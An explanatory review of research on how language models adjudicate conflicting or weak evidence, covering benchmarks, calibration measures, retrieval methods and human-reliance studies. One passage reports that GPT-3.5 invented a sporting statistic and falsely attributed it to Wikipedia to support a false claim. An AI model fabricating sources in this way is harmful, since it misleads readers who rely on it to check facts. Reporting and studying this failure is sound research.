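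Another trial tested methylphenidate for fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. The researchers reported that fatigue fell significantly in the methylphenidate group but not in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 answered that the drug reduces fatigue. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups' improvements directly and concluded that there was no difference. A change can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two changes are similar in size. To detect this problem, a model has to evaluate the trial's choice of comparison.

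DeepSeek V3's answers did sometimes show this kind of caution. In a trial of 87 infants, two in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", as the reviewers had, and gave the small number of cases as the reason. No other model got that question right.

Across the benchmark, models seldom chose "uncertain effect" and did worst on questions where that was the correct answer. They were more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism towards weak studies.

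The researchers tried a prompt that told models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence using a table. The weakness remained, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. The table ranks studies mainly by type, with randomised trials near the top, so it may not help much when all the studies are trials. The models also based their final answers on their own summaries of the articles, which may have left out important details.

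### How strong the case against the models is

The individual errors support the conclusion about scepticism better than the overall figures do. Reviewers mostly call an effect uncertain when the evidence is weak, so a model that rarely uses that label will be less accurate on weak evidence. The low accuracy on weak studies and the rare use of "uncertain effect" are therefore partly the same finding.

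Polzak and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41.2% when none did. But they decided whether a study agreed by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer from that study alone, which nearly repeats the test itself when a question has only one study. The 41.2% arguably reflects well on the model, since it often reached the reviewers' conclusion from studies that had each, on their own, led it to an answer different from theirs.

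Some of the reference answers are debatable too. The researchers recorded "no significant difference" in a review as "no difference", although a study can miss significance because it is small. On one question, about a heart device meant to prevent strokes, three trials found no significant benefit in their main analyses (p = 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08), but the third did find one in an analysis that grouped patients by the treatment they had received. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", and the benchmark marked it wrong.

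Polzak and colleagues object that reviews usually rely on the main, "intention-to-treat" analysis, which counts patients in the group they were assigned to. This is a good reason to discount the third trial's extra analysis, because patients who complete a treatment may differ from those who don't. Still, a p-value of 0.08 doesn't show that the device has no effect, so "uncertain effect" is a reasonable answer.

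No human experts took the same test. The reference answers come from reviewers who could draw on full articles, while the models often had only abstracts, which may leave out the details needed to judge bias. The 62.4% therefore measures agreement with Cochrane under harder conditions than the reviewers faced.

### Evidence described as strong or weak

The task is easier for a model when the text itself indicates how strong the evidence is. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) used a language model to write stronger and weaker versions of the evidence for science questions, then showed them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The stronger version might cite a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment instead of a witness.

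Both models stated higher confidence when they read the stronger version, so they did respond to these descriptions. But when the versions differed in the credibility of the source or the amount of detail, the models answered more accurately with the weaker one. Both versions contained the right answer, so the experiment can't show whether a model would reject a weak study that was wrong.

Kim and colleagues also tested evidence that contradicted itself. On 200 science questions, GPT-4o's average confidence was 92.5% without evidence and 98.6% with correct evidence. When the researchers added sentences that contradicted half of the correct evidence, its confidence was still 97.7%. That confidence may be justified, because GPT-4o answered 90.5% of the questions correctly and had presumably recognised which sentences were true. A passage from an unrelated question was a cleaner test because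 it should have left confidence unchanged, but it lowered GPT-4o's confidence to 86.1%.

These figures measure the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change with the evidence. To find out whether a model adjusts its confidence by the right amount, researchers have to keep the claim the same while the evidence changes.

### EDB-Bio

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models with a benchmark called EDB-Bio. Most of the researchers work at the company Edison Scientific. The benchmark uses real data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. For each test case, the researchers hid one result, stated the hypothesis it tests and showed the model up to 16 related results.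 The model had to give the probability that the hidden result supports the hypothesis.

One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence includes two statistically significant results, one showing that the drug lowers the gene's activity in lung cells and the other showing that it raises the activity by a similar amount in skin cells. These results needn't contradict each other, because the drug may act differently in different cells. Neither used the stomach cells, so the reader has to judge how well each result applies to them. The hidden result supported the hypothesis.

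The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\theta_i)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *θ* is 1 if the hidden result supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the hypothesis is supported and 0.64 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always said 50% would score 0.25.

### Good rankings and poor probabilities

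GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 distinguished supported hypotheses from unsupported ones better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752 respectively. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, and the 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Both models therefore did significantly worse than that baseline, though Igoe and colleagues describe them only as not significantly better.

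The models' main error was assigning probabilities that were too low, probably in part because of the test's design. Only about 9% of the original drug measurements were significant, and cells needed the gene in 9.7% of the gene measurements, but the researchers selected cases so that half the hypotheses were supported. Expecting most such hypotheses to fail would be sensible in a laboratory, but it would make a model badly calibrated on this test. Both models did best on the genetic variants, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 there. But telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so the base rate may not be the whole explanation.

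The researchers also used known outcomes to fit a formula that shifts and stretches each model's log-odds. This lowered the Brier scores to 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.200 for Claude Opus 5, with almost no change in the rankings. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information on the wrong scale. Applying this correction to an open question requires a set of similar questions with known answers.

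### Overreacting to each result

To study individual results, Igoe and colleagues asked for a probability before any evidence and again after each new result. They measured the change as a weight of evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds changed. Suppose a result moves a model from 20% to 40%. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67, and

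$$10\log_{10}2.67\approx 4.3\ \text{decibans}.$$

The researchers then checked whether the outcomes justified changes of that size. Among cases in which a model had started from similar probabilities, they measured how much more often hypotheses turned out to be supported after a large upward change than after almost no change. The slope *β* is the change in log-odds that the outcomes justified per unit of change in the model's log-odds. If *β* is 1, the changes are the right size on average. If *β* is 0.5, the change of 4.3 decibans should have been about 2.1, moving the model from 20% to 29%.

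Every model had a slope below 1, meaning it overreacted. The lowest slope was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 answering without reasoning, whose changes were about eight times too large. The highest was 0.89, for a model the researchers had trained on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell between these two.

Random variation exaggerates the problem. A model that writes out its probability might give 40% on one attempt and 45% on the next from the same evidence, and the measure counts that difference as a reaction to the new result. But one of the trained models has no such randomness, and its slope was still 0.41.

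A model can overreact to each result and still end with probabilities that are too low, because the slope measures the size of each step, while the final probability also depends on where the model started. Suppose that half of all hypotheses are true and that a supporting result deserves a likelihood ratio of 2. By Bayes' rule, a careful reader moves from 50% to 67%. A model that starts at 10% and treats the ratio as 4 moves to 31%, which is still far too low even though its step is twice as large as it should be in log odds. If the result had instead been equally strong evidence against the hypothesis, the reader would have moved to 33% and the model to 3%.

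This imaginary model ranks the hypotheses correctly, but its average Brier score is 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the reader and 0.25 for always predicting 50%. If its steps were the right size, its score would be even worse, 0.38, because the large steps partly offset the low start. A better Brier score therefore doesn't prove that a model weighs each study better.

Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out. After 16 results, Claude Opus 5 had moved towards the truth by an average of only 1.39 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4.

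### What training changed

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on 32,000 cases from each of the three areas, using rewards based on proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really believes. For the Brier score, if the true chance is *q* and the model says *p*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

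They called the trained models Ibis0. Two versions write a probability, one of them after reasoning. The third, a classifier, produces a number directly, and the researchers trained it with a different proper scoring rule, cross-entropy. The last column below shows how much further a strong result moved each model when it came first in a list of ten than when it came later:

| Model | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | AUROC | Effect of coming first (decibans) |
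|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 | −0.27 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 | +0.18 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 | −0.27 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 | +1.01 |

Training greatly improved the probabilities. The classifier had the best Brier score and AUROC but also the largest order effect. An effect of 1.01 decibans would move a probability from 50% to 56% solely because of the position of one result. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear order effect, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly less weight to a result that came first. Small models showed much larger order effects when they read pairs of health pages, though that test used long web pages and required a yes-or-no answer.

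The classifier was also inconsistent when it was given a supporting result together with an equal and opposite one. Its response to the pair differed from the sum of its responses to each result alone by 4.16 decibans, compared with 0.26 for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 1 for the other two Ibis0 models. The sum isn't necessarily the right standard, because the researchers made the opposing result by reversing the original and keeping the other details the same. A careful reader who saw both might suspect a recording error.

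Some of the classifier's success came from what it learned in training rather than from weighing the evidence. On the genetic variants, it gave the correct outcome an average probability of 72.9% before it saw any evidence, and seeing 16 results raised that by only 5 points. When the researchers trained it on two of the areas and tested it on the third, it kept much of the improvement in calibration but almost none in ranking. They note that the calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses were true in every area.

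The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 is uneven because the same team built the test and trained a model on thousands of similar cases, while the other two had no such training. On the drug data, even a simple statistical model given only the numbers, without the names of the drugs or genes, scored 0.221 after training, compared with 0.338 for Claude Opus 5. The team has released its data, code and trained models, so others can check the results.

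EDB-Bio also presents each result as a structured summary, with its figures set out and a label describing how it relates to the hypothesis, such as "same drug as target, different cell line". A model that reads ordinary papers has to find the figures, work out how they relate to the hypothesis, and notice problems such as the missing test data in the school trial.

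## Methods for making adjudication more reliable

Developers can try to correct these errors before a model reads the documents, while it reads them, when it chooses an answer, or during training. Most methods target only one error, so a developer needs to know which errors a system makes before choosing a method.

### Cleaning up the search results

The easiest change is to merge identical passages and list their sources together, which would deal with the repeated tables in *Whose Facts Win?*. The researchers expect merging to be harder with real documents, and they warn against doing it without considering the sources.

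Exact copies are easy to find, but a journalist's rewrite of a press release may share few phrases with the original. A looser match would catch more rewrites, but it could also merge two separate studies that report similar results in similar language. Merging them could wrongly reduce their influence. When Liu, Zhou and Wang merged text from four separate sources into one record, the text lost much of its influence.

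To detect order effects, a developer can run the system again with the passages rearranged and treat a changed answer as a warning. In Han and colleagues' tests on pairs of health pages, Qwen3-8B's answer changed on 16.5% of the pairs, and its accuracy in each order implies that it was right in both orders on about 75% and wrong in both on about 8%. If the model withheld the answers that changed, it would therefore be right on about 90% of the questions it answered, compared with 83.5% if it answered every question with the pages in a random order. The second run doubles the computation and doesn't detect the 8% of answers that are wrong in both orders.

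Five passages have 120 possible orders, so a developer testing the effect of order would have to try a sample. Some answers also change by chance. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash name the type of conflict in sets of search results. Shuffling the results changed its answer on 9.4% of queries, but repeating an identical prompt also changed it on 3.4%. A developer should measure how often answers change on identical prompts before attributing changes to the order.

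### Telling the model about its sources

A model may lack the information that an outlet has a record of publishing false stories. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested whether supplying this information helps, and at what stage. They took claims that fact-checkers had already judged, rewrote them as yes-or-no questions, and collected the top ten Google results for each. For example, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency disagreed on whether the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. The resulting dataset is called CONFACT.

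The background came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose volunteers assess news outlets. The researchers used it in three ways. At retrieval, they dropped documents from outlets with low ratings. At ranking, they gave each paragraph the score

$$s=s_{\text{relevance}}+\beta\, s_{\text{credibility}}$$

where *β* sets how much credibility counts, and passed on the paragraphs with the highest scores. At the answering stage, they left the selection alone and placed a description of the outlet next to each paragraph. For the 611 claims, Ge and colleagues report these accuracies when the models answered directly:

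| Where the background entered | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Retrieval | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Ranking | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Answering | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Only the answering stage helped all three models noticeably, and ranking by credibility made all three worse. A respected outlet may have little to say about the claim, so this ranking can push out a more relevant paragraph. Reducing a written description to one number also discards detail, such as which subjects an outlet has been wrong about.

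The benefit was small even at the best stage. Ge and colleagues mention improvements of 5 and 10 points, but adding background to an otherwise identical prompt gained 0.8 to 2.3 points. Without background, asking Llama 3.1 to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 77.6%, and adding background to that prompt raised it only to 78.1%. Step-by-step reasoning made the other two models less accurate.

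A system that always answered "no" would score 79.5% on accuracy, higher than almost every figure in the table, because the right answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 claims. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives the "yes" and "no" claims equal weight. Adding background at the answering stage raised macro-F1 from 66.1 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 and from 70.8 to 73.1 for Mistral, so the gain doesn't come only from answering "no" more often.

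Background made little difference to people's accuracy either. Four language-technology researchers judged 20 of the claims between them. They were right 49.5% of the time without background and 50.3% with it, although a test this small could easily miss a real benefit.

Someone also has to supply the descriptions of the outlets. Ge and colleagues had a model write them for outlets that the website didn't cover, and saw no clear improvement. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides a store of 21,921 web documents about 200 news outlets, so that researchers can generate such descriptions without paying for searches. It then compares model-written descriptions with those on Media Bias/Fact Check, fact by fact.

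No model reproduced 30% of the facts. GPT-4o mini did best, with 28.3% from its own knowledge and 29.9% with documents from the store. GPT-5 mini reproduced 27.8% with the documents and got 5.5% wrong, the lowest error rate of any model that used the store. A missing fact may not matter if the description still identifies an unreliable outlet, but these models would often leave out facts that a human reviewer thought worth including. A model that writes a description from web pages also has to adjudicate between those pages, so it may repeat the errors that the description was meant to prevent.

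### Naming the type of conflict first

Models often present an outdated figure as one side of a debate, or present a real debate as settled. One remedy is to have the model decide why the documents disagree before it answers. Cattan and colleagues tried this with their five types of conflict. In the two-step version, the model named the type in one call and received it as a hint in the next. In the one-step version, it read the definitions of all five types, then named one and answered in a single reply.

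The two-step version raised the share of suitable answers by an average of 9 points across the models. The one-step version raised it by 3 to 17 points, depending on the model. Giving the model the correct type from the dataset raised it by 24 points, so models lose much of the possible gain when they guess the type wrong.

The improvement also varied widely by query type. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, the two-step version raised the share of suitable answers from 36.2% to 73.3% on queries where opinions or research results conflicted. On queries without conflict, the share fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, presumably because the model sometimes wrongly identified a conflict. Results for the other types barely changed. A system that mostly handles simple factual questions might therefore gain nothing from the extra call.

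A system has to name the conflict type once for every query, so the cost adds up. Khatri and colleagues tested 11 "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability without writing any text. On 406 of Cattan and colleagues' queries, these models named the correct type 50.0% to 67.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The decision models that weren't free cost $0.04 to $0.41 per thousand queries, while the two Gemini models cost $1.66 and $3.65.

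A developer can also combine a cheap model with an expensive one. The researchers took the quarter of queries on which each decision model was least confident and sent them to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eight of the 11 combinations were statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. Perplexity's Decider v1.2, for example, rose from 66.7% to 70.2%. With a sample of this size, a combination could be a few points worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash and still be statistically tied with it.

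False sources were harder to detect. The researchers took 96 queries without conflict and rewrote one result in each so that it gave a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these sets as containing misinformation, and the decision models labelled 7.3% to 66.7%. Jev 1.13, which had the highest rate, also applied the label to 17.7% of the unaltered sets. Most of the decision models gave the misinformation label a higher probability when a false source was present, but often not high enough to make it their first choice. A developer could catch more false sources by lowering the threshold for a warning, but this would also produce more false alarms.

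Khatri and colleagues also repeated the test of whether a named type improves the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers, and two models judged whether each did what its type required:

| Type given to the model | Suitable answers, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Suitable answers, judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 89.7% |
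| Correct type from the dataset | 95.3% | 96.8% |

Both judges found that the correct type helped, but only one found a significant benefit from the predicted type. Although that judge agreed with human annotators slightly more often than the other (92% against 87%), it had also written the answers, and neither judge saw the search results. The 9-point gain that Cattan and colleagues found from the predicted type is therefore less secure than the 24-point gain from the correct type.

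### Handling each type differently

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, go further by using a separate procedure for each type of conflict. Their system compares retrieved documents in pairs, so five documents produce ten comparisons. A small classifier decides whether each pair conflicts, and if its confidence is below 70%, GPT-4o-mini decides instead. The classifier handled 73% of the pairs alone. Detection cost 62% less than sending every pair to GPT-4o-mini, but was less accurate (90.8% versus 95.1%).

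If documents differ because of their age, the system favours the newest. If they express different opinions, it presents each view with its source. For factual conflicts, GPT-4o-mini scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the other documents, and the system ranks them by a weighted combination of the five scores.

Each criterion's weight depends on how much the documents' scores differ on it. If all five documents score 0.8 for relevance, relevance gets a weight of zero because it can't separate them. However, documents can also differ widely on a criterion that poorly predicts which one is correct. In 200 factual cases that people had judged, the ranking chose the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a model simply picked one.

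The whole system's accuracy was 5.3 to 6.1 points higher than that of its closest rival, a single prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini to find, classify and resolve any conflicts. Part of this lead may have arisen because GPT-4o, which graded both, gave the system's answers higher marks for their labels and source notes. The lead fell to between 3.1 and 3.7 points when the researchers removed those notes from the system's answers and left the rival's grades unchanged.

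The test questions are a further weakness. In one of the three sets, NQ-Conflict, GPT-4o inserted conflicts into the documents for 375 of the 500 questions. In a human check of 100, 91% of the insertions had worked. The researchers treat this set as supplementary and base their main conclusions on the other two, which they call naturally occurring. But in one of those, Xie and colleagues' dataset, ChatGPT wrote the passages that oppose a model's answer. The researchers also trained the detector on other questions from that dataset. Only the third set, AmbigQA, comes close to ordinary disagreement, and there the system was right on 65.8% of questions and the single prompt on 60.5%. The small classifier's score for naming the type of conflict fell from 74.3% on NQ-Conflict to 65.7% on AmbigQA.

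### One agent for each document

When a model reads all the documents together, one that supports a less common answer can get lost among the rest. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, propose a system called MADAM-RAG that reads them separately. It runs a copy of the same language model, called an agent, on each document. In the first round, each agent answers the question from its own document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, combines the replies into an answer *y* with an explanation *e*. In round *t*, the agent for document *dᵢ* receives both and may revise its reply:

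$$r_i^{(t)}=L_i\big(q,\,d_i,\,y^{(t-1)},\,e^{(t-1)}\big)$$

Here *q* is the question and *L* is the language model. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds, or sooner if it meets an early stopping rule.

In the paper's example, someone asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, and another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name. A third wrongly gives 1998 for the basketball player. The aggregator should report the first two years, state which person each belongs to, and reject the third. A majority vote would fail because it can return only one year.

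On ambiguous questions with Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG scored 11.4 points higher than Astute RAG, an earlier method that groups documents and filters out unreliable ones. On questions with false documents, it led by 13.1 points with Qwen2.5 72B. The aggregator seems to matter more than the discussion. With Llama 3.3 70B and false documents, the aggregator accounted for 19 points of accuracy and the extra rounds of discussion for 5.3.

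Wang and colleagues also built a harder test, RAMDocs, which combines ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant ones. It has 500 questions with an average of 5.5 documents each, and the number of documents supporting each correct answer varies. Existing systems scored at most 32.6% with Llama 3.3 70B, and they did worse as the support for different answers became more uneven. MADAM-RAG reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it.

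If the search returns four copies of a false page, MADAM-RAG gives each copy its own agent, and the aggregator receives four replies that agree. Reading the documents separately keeps a long document from crowding out a short one, but it doesn't reveal that several documents share an origin. The false documents in RAMDocs may also be unusually easy to reject, because they were made by swapping the answer in a real page, which can leave clues that the page was altered.

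The method takes a lot of computation. Six documents and three rounds would take 18 agent calls and three aggregator calls, compared with one call for an ordinary system.

### Stating how far to trust the documents

Sometimes the conflict is between the retrieved text and what the model learned in training. Most methods settle it with a fixed rule, such as always following the text. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule can suit every collection of documents. They give a system one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. If a share *π* of the documents is right, a fixed rule has the expected score

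$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S(1)+(1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where *S*(1) is its score when the document is right and *S*(0) its score when the document is wrong. Suppose a rule scores 0.7 with right documents and −0.6 with wrong ones. It averages 0.57 in a collection where 90% of the documents are right, and −0.21 in one where 30% are.

AdaCAD, an existing method, gives a document more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. But a large change doesn't show whether the document or the model is wrong, so AdaCAD can give a false document more influence. Pham and Tran tested this with false documents on questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer correctly by itself. The model answered 69.7% of them incorrectly with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% with an ordinary prompt.

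Their own system asks the user to state *π*. It first has the model write down what it knows about the question six times, since a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses. It then produces an answer that reports both what the document says and what the model knows. If the task requires a single answer, a small classifier gives each candidate a probability *P*. The classifier learned from data in which a quarter of the documents were right (*π*₀ = 0.25), so the system adjusts every candidate that comes from the document:

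$$\operatorname{logit}P'=\operatorname{logit}P+\operatorname{logit}\pi-\operatorname{logit}\pi_0$$

The logit of a probability is its log-odds. The system returns the most probable candidate if its probability is above 50%, and otherwise returns none.

Suppose a document gives one date for an event and the model produces another from memory. The classifier assigns 30% to the document's date and 45% to the model's. If the user also expects a quarter of the documents to be right, these probabilities stay the same. Neither date passes 50%, so the system doesn't choose between them, but the user can still see the date from each source. If the user expects 80% of the documents to be right, the odds that a document is right are 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 3, which is 12 times as high. This raises the odds on the document's date from 0.43 to 5.1, a probability of 84%, and the system gives that date.

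The adjustment is incomplete because it doesn't change the probability of the model's own answer. If the user expects only 10% of the documents to be right, the probability of the document's date falls to 12.5%, but that of the model's date stays at 45%, so the system still declines. Under the same assumptions, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of the model's date to 56%, because the alternatives become more likely when the document is less likely to be right.

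Pham and Tran developed the system on GRACE, a set of questions each paired with a set of facts that is correct, incomplete, false or contradictory. The system's score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B. The best of the other methods scored 29.4 and 27.5 with the same models. Simpler methods sometimes did better in the more demanding tests, which used other datasets and predictions that the researchers had registered in advance.

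Pham and Tran's system scored −29.1 with Llama on Wu and colleagues' ClashEval questions, 89% of which came with an altered document. An ordinary prompt scored about −40. GenRead, which ignores the document and answers from the model's knowledge, scored −9.5, mainly because it declined to answer 62% of the questions. Declining every question would have scored zero, higher than all three. GenRead's advantage depended on how many documents were false, and when the documents were unaltered, it scored 53.9 points below Pham and Tran's system.

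On yes-or-no questions about housing law, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. Qwen's own knowledge was wrong on 60% of these questions, so consulting it hurt more than it helped. Raising *π* to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8.

The classifier also transferred poorly to the ClashEval documents, where it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Even with the correct *π*, a user would still be adjusting inaccurate probabilities. Checking a sample of documents by hand would give a reasonable estimate of *π*, but the classifier may need new training data for each kind of question.

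### Training a model to ignore repeats

In *Whose Facts Win?*, telling models not to let repetition influence their choice made them somewhat less likely to follow repeated tables, but it usually wasn't enough to restore their original preferences. The researchers therefore trained Gemma 3 4B to respond to a repeated table as it would if the table appeared once.

They used two versions of the model. The "teacher" is the original and doesn't change. The "student" starts out the same, and training adjusts a small set of added weights. Each training example has a prompt *U*, with two conflicting tables, and a prompt *R*, in which one of those tables appears again. The student learns by minimising

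$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(U)\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(R)\big)$$

where *t* and *s* are the probabilities that the teacher and student give the two answers. *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student close to the original model when nothing repeats. The second penalises the student if a repeat moves it away from the answer the teacher gave without one. With *λ* = 0.2, the second term counts four times as much.

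For example, suppose the teacher assigns answer A a probability of 60% when each table appears once. The student also assigns it 60% in that case, but 80% when A's table appears twice. The first term is zero and the second divergence is 0.105, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.105, or 0.084. If training lowers the 80% to 65%, the loss falls to about 0.004.

The training examples covered 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising names. Before training, showing a table without a source twice, against one from a government agency, moved the model by 45.9 points. After training, the repetition moved it by 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%. When neither table was repeated, the model's preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5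 points, or 72.5% of its original size.

In the comparison between government agencies and social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%. The original preference grew from 3.4 to 9.1 points, so training did more than preserve it. The trained model was also prompted to consider credibility, which may explain some of the change.

This is a large reduction for a modest amount of training, but the repeats were identical tables and the model had only two answers to choose from. *Whose Facts Win?* doesn't show whether the student would also ignore paraphrased repeats. The method also trains the student to match the teacher's preferences, so if the original model favors the wrong kind of source, the student learns to do the same more consistently.

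### Costs and remaining errors

| Method | Extra cost | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Merging copies | A text comparison | Order effects, and paraphrases that the software misses |
| Reversing the order | A second run | Repetition bias, and errors that occur in both orders |
| Source background when answering | A description of each outlet and a longer prompt | Repetition bias and order effects |
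| Naming the type of conflict | Another call, or up to $0.41 per thousand queries with a decision model | Judging which side has the better evidence |
| *ConflictRAG* | 2.6 cents per query for detection | Repetition bias, since copies raise each other's score for agreement |
| MADAM-RAG | A call for each document in every round, plus the aggregator | Repetition bias, since each copy gets its own agent |
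| Pham and Tran's system | 5 to 6 seconds per question, and a trained classifier | Weighing one passage against another |
| Training against repeats | One training run, then nothing per answer | Order effects and misplaced trust in sources |

Several of these methods could work together. For instance, merging copies before MADAM-RAG assigns its agents would reduce the number of model calls and of false replies that agree. But the combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Source background lengthens the prompt, and Qwen2 gained least from it, which Ge and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty with long inputs. Comparisons between the methods are also scarce. *ConflictRAG* describes multi-agent discussion as resource-intensive but doesn't include MADAM-RAG among the six systems it was tested against, so a developer can't tell from the published scores which would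 do better on the same documents.

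## People who rely on a model's summary of both sides

Even a system that combines these methods will sometimes get the evidence wrong, and the reader is often the last person who could notice. A model's summary of both sides saves the reader time, but it helps them judge the evidence only if they do so at least as well as they would by reading the passages themselves.

### Explanations and passages

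In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

There were five groups of 16 workers, and each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 that included its verdict. The fourth group saw two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation with a verdict. GPT-3.5 based its explanations on the same ten paragraphs, and its verdicts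 were right 78% of the time.

In the table, the columns separate the claims by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right, including for the groups that never saw the verdict:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the verdict was right | Accuracy where the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
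| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with GPT-3.5's explanation and 73% with the paragraphs. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

Arguments on both sides removed most of that harm, but they lowered accuracy by 14 points when the verdict was right. They were not significantly better than the paragraphs in either column. Adding the explanation to the paragraphs didn't significantly improve on the paragraphs alone, and people took slightly longer.

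One reason the paired arguments didn't help more is that GPT-3.5 could invent a fact to support a false claim. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. GPT-3.5 falsely attributed this ranking to Wikipedia in the supporting argument, but correctly ranked him fifth in the opposing one. A reader who saw only the two arguments couldn't tell which number was in the source.

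This study was a hard test of the two-sided format because every claim was either true or false, so one of the two arguments always supported the wrong answer. When scientists really disagree, a model can summarize both sides without inventing an argument. The study also had small groups and used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

### Catching errors and accepting answers

A larger experiment found a similar pattern. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. People checked them using the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or an explanation written by a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B.

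The researchers report overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer. Together with the 30% error rate, these two figures give approximate values for the last two columns:

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
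| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 41% |

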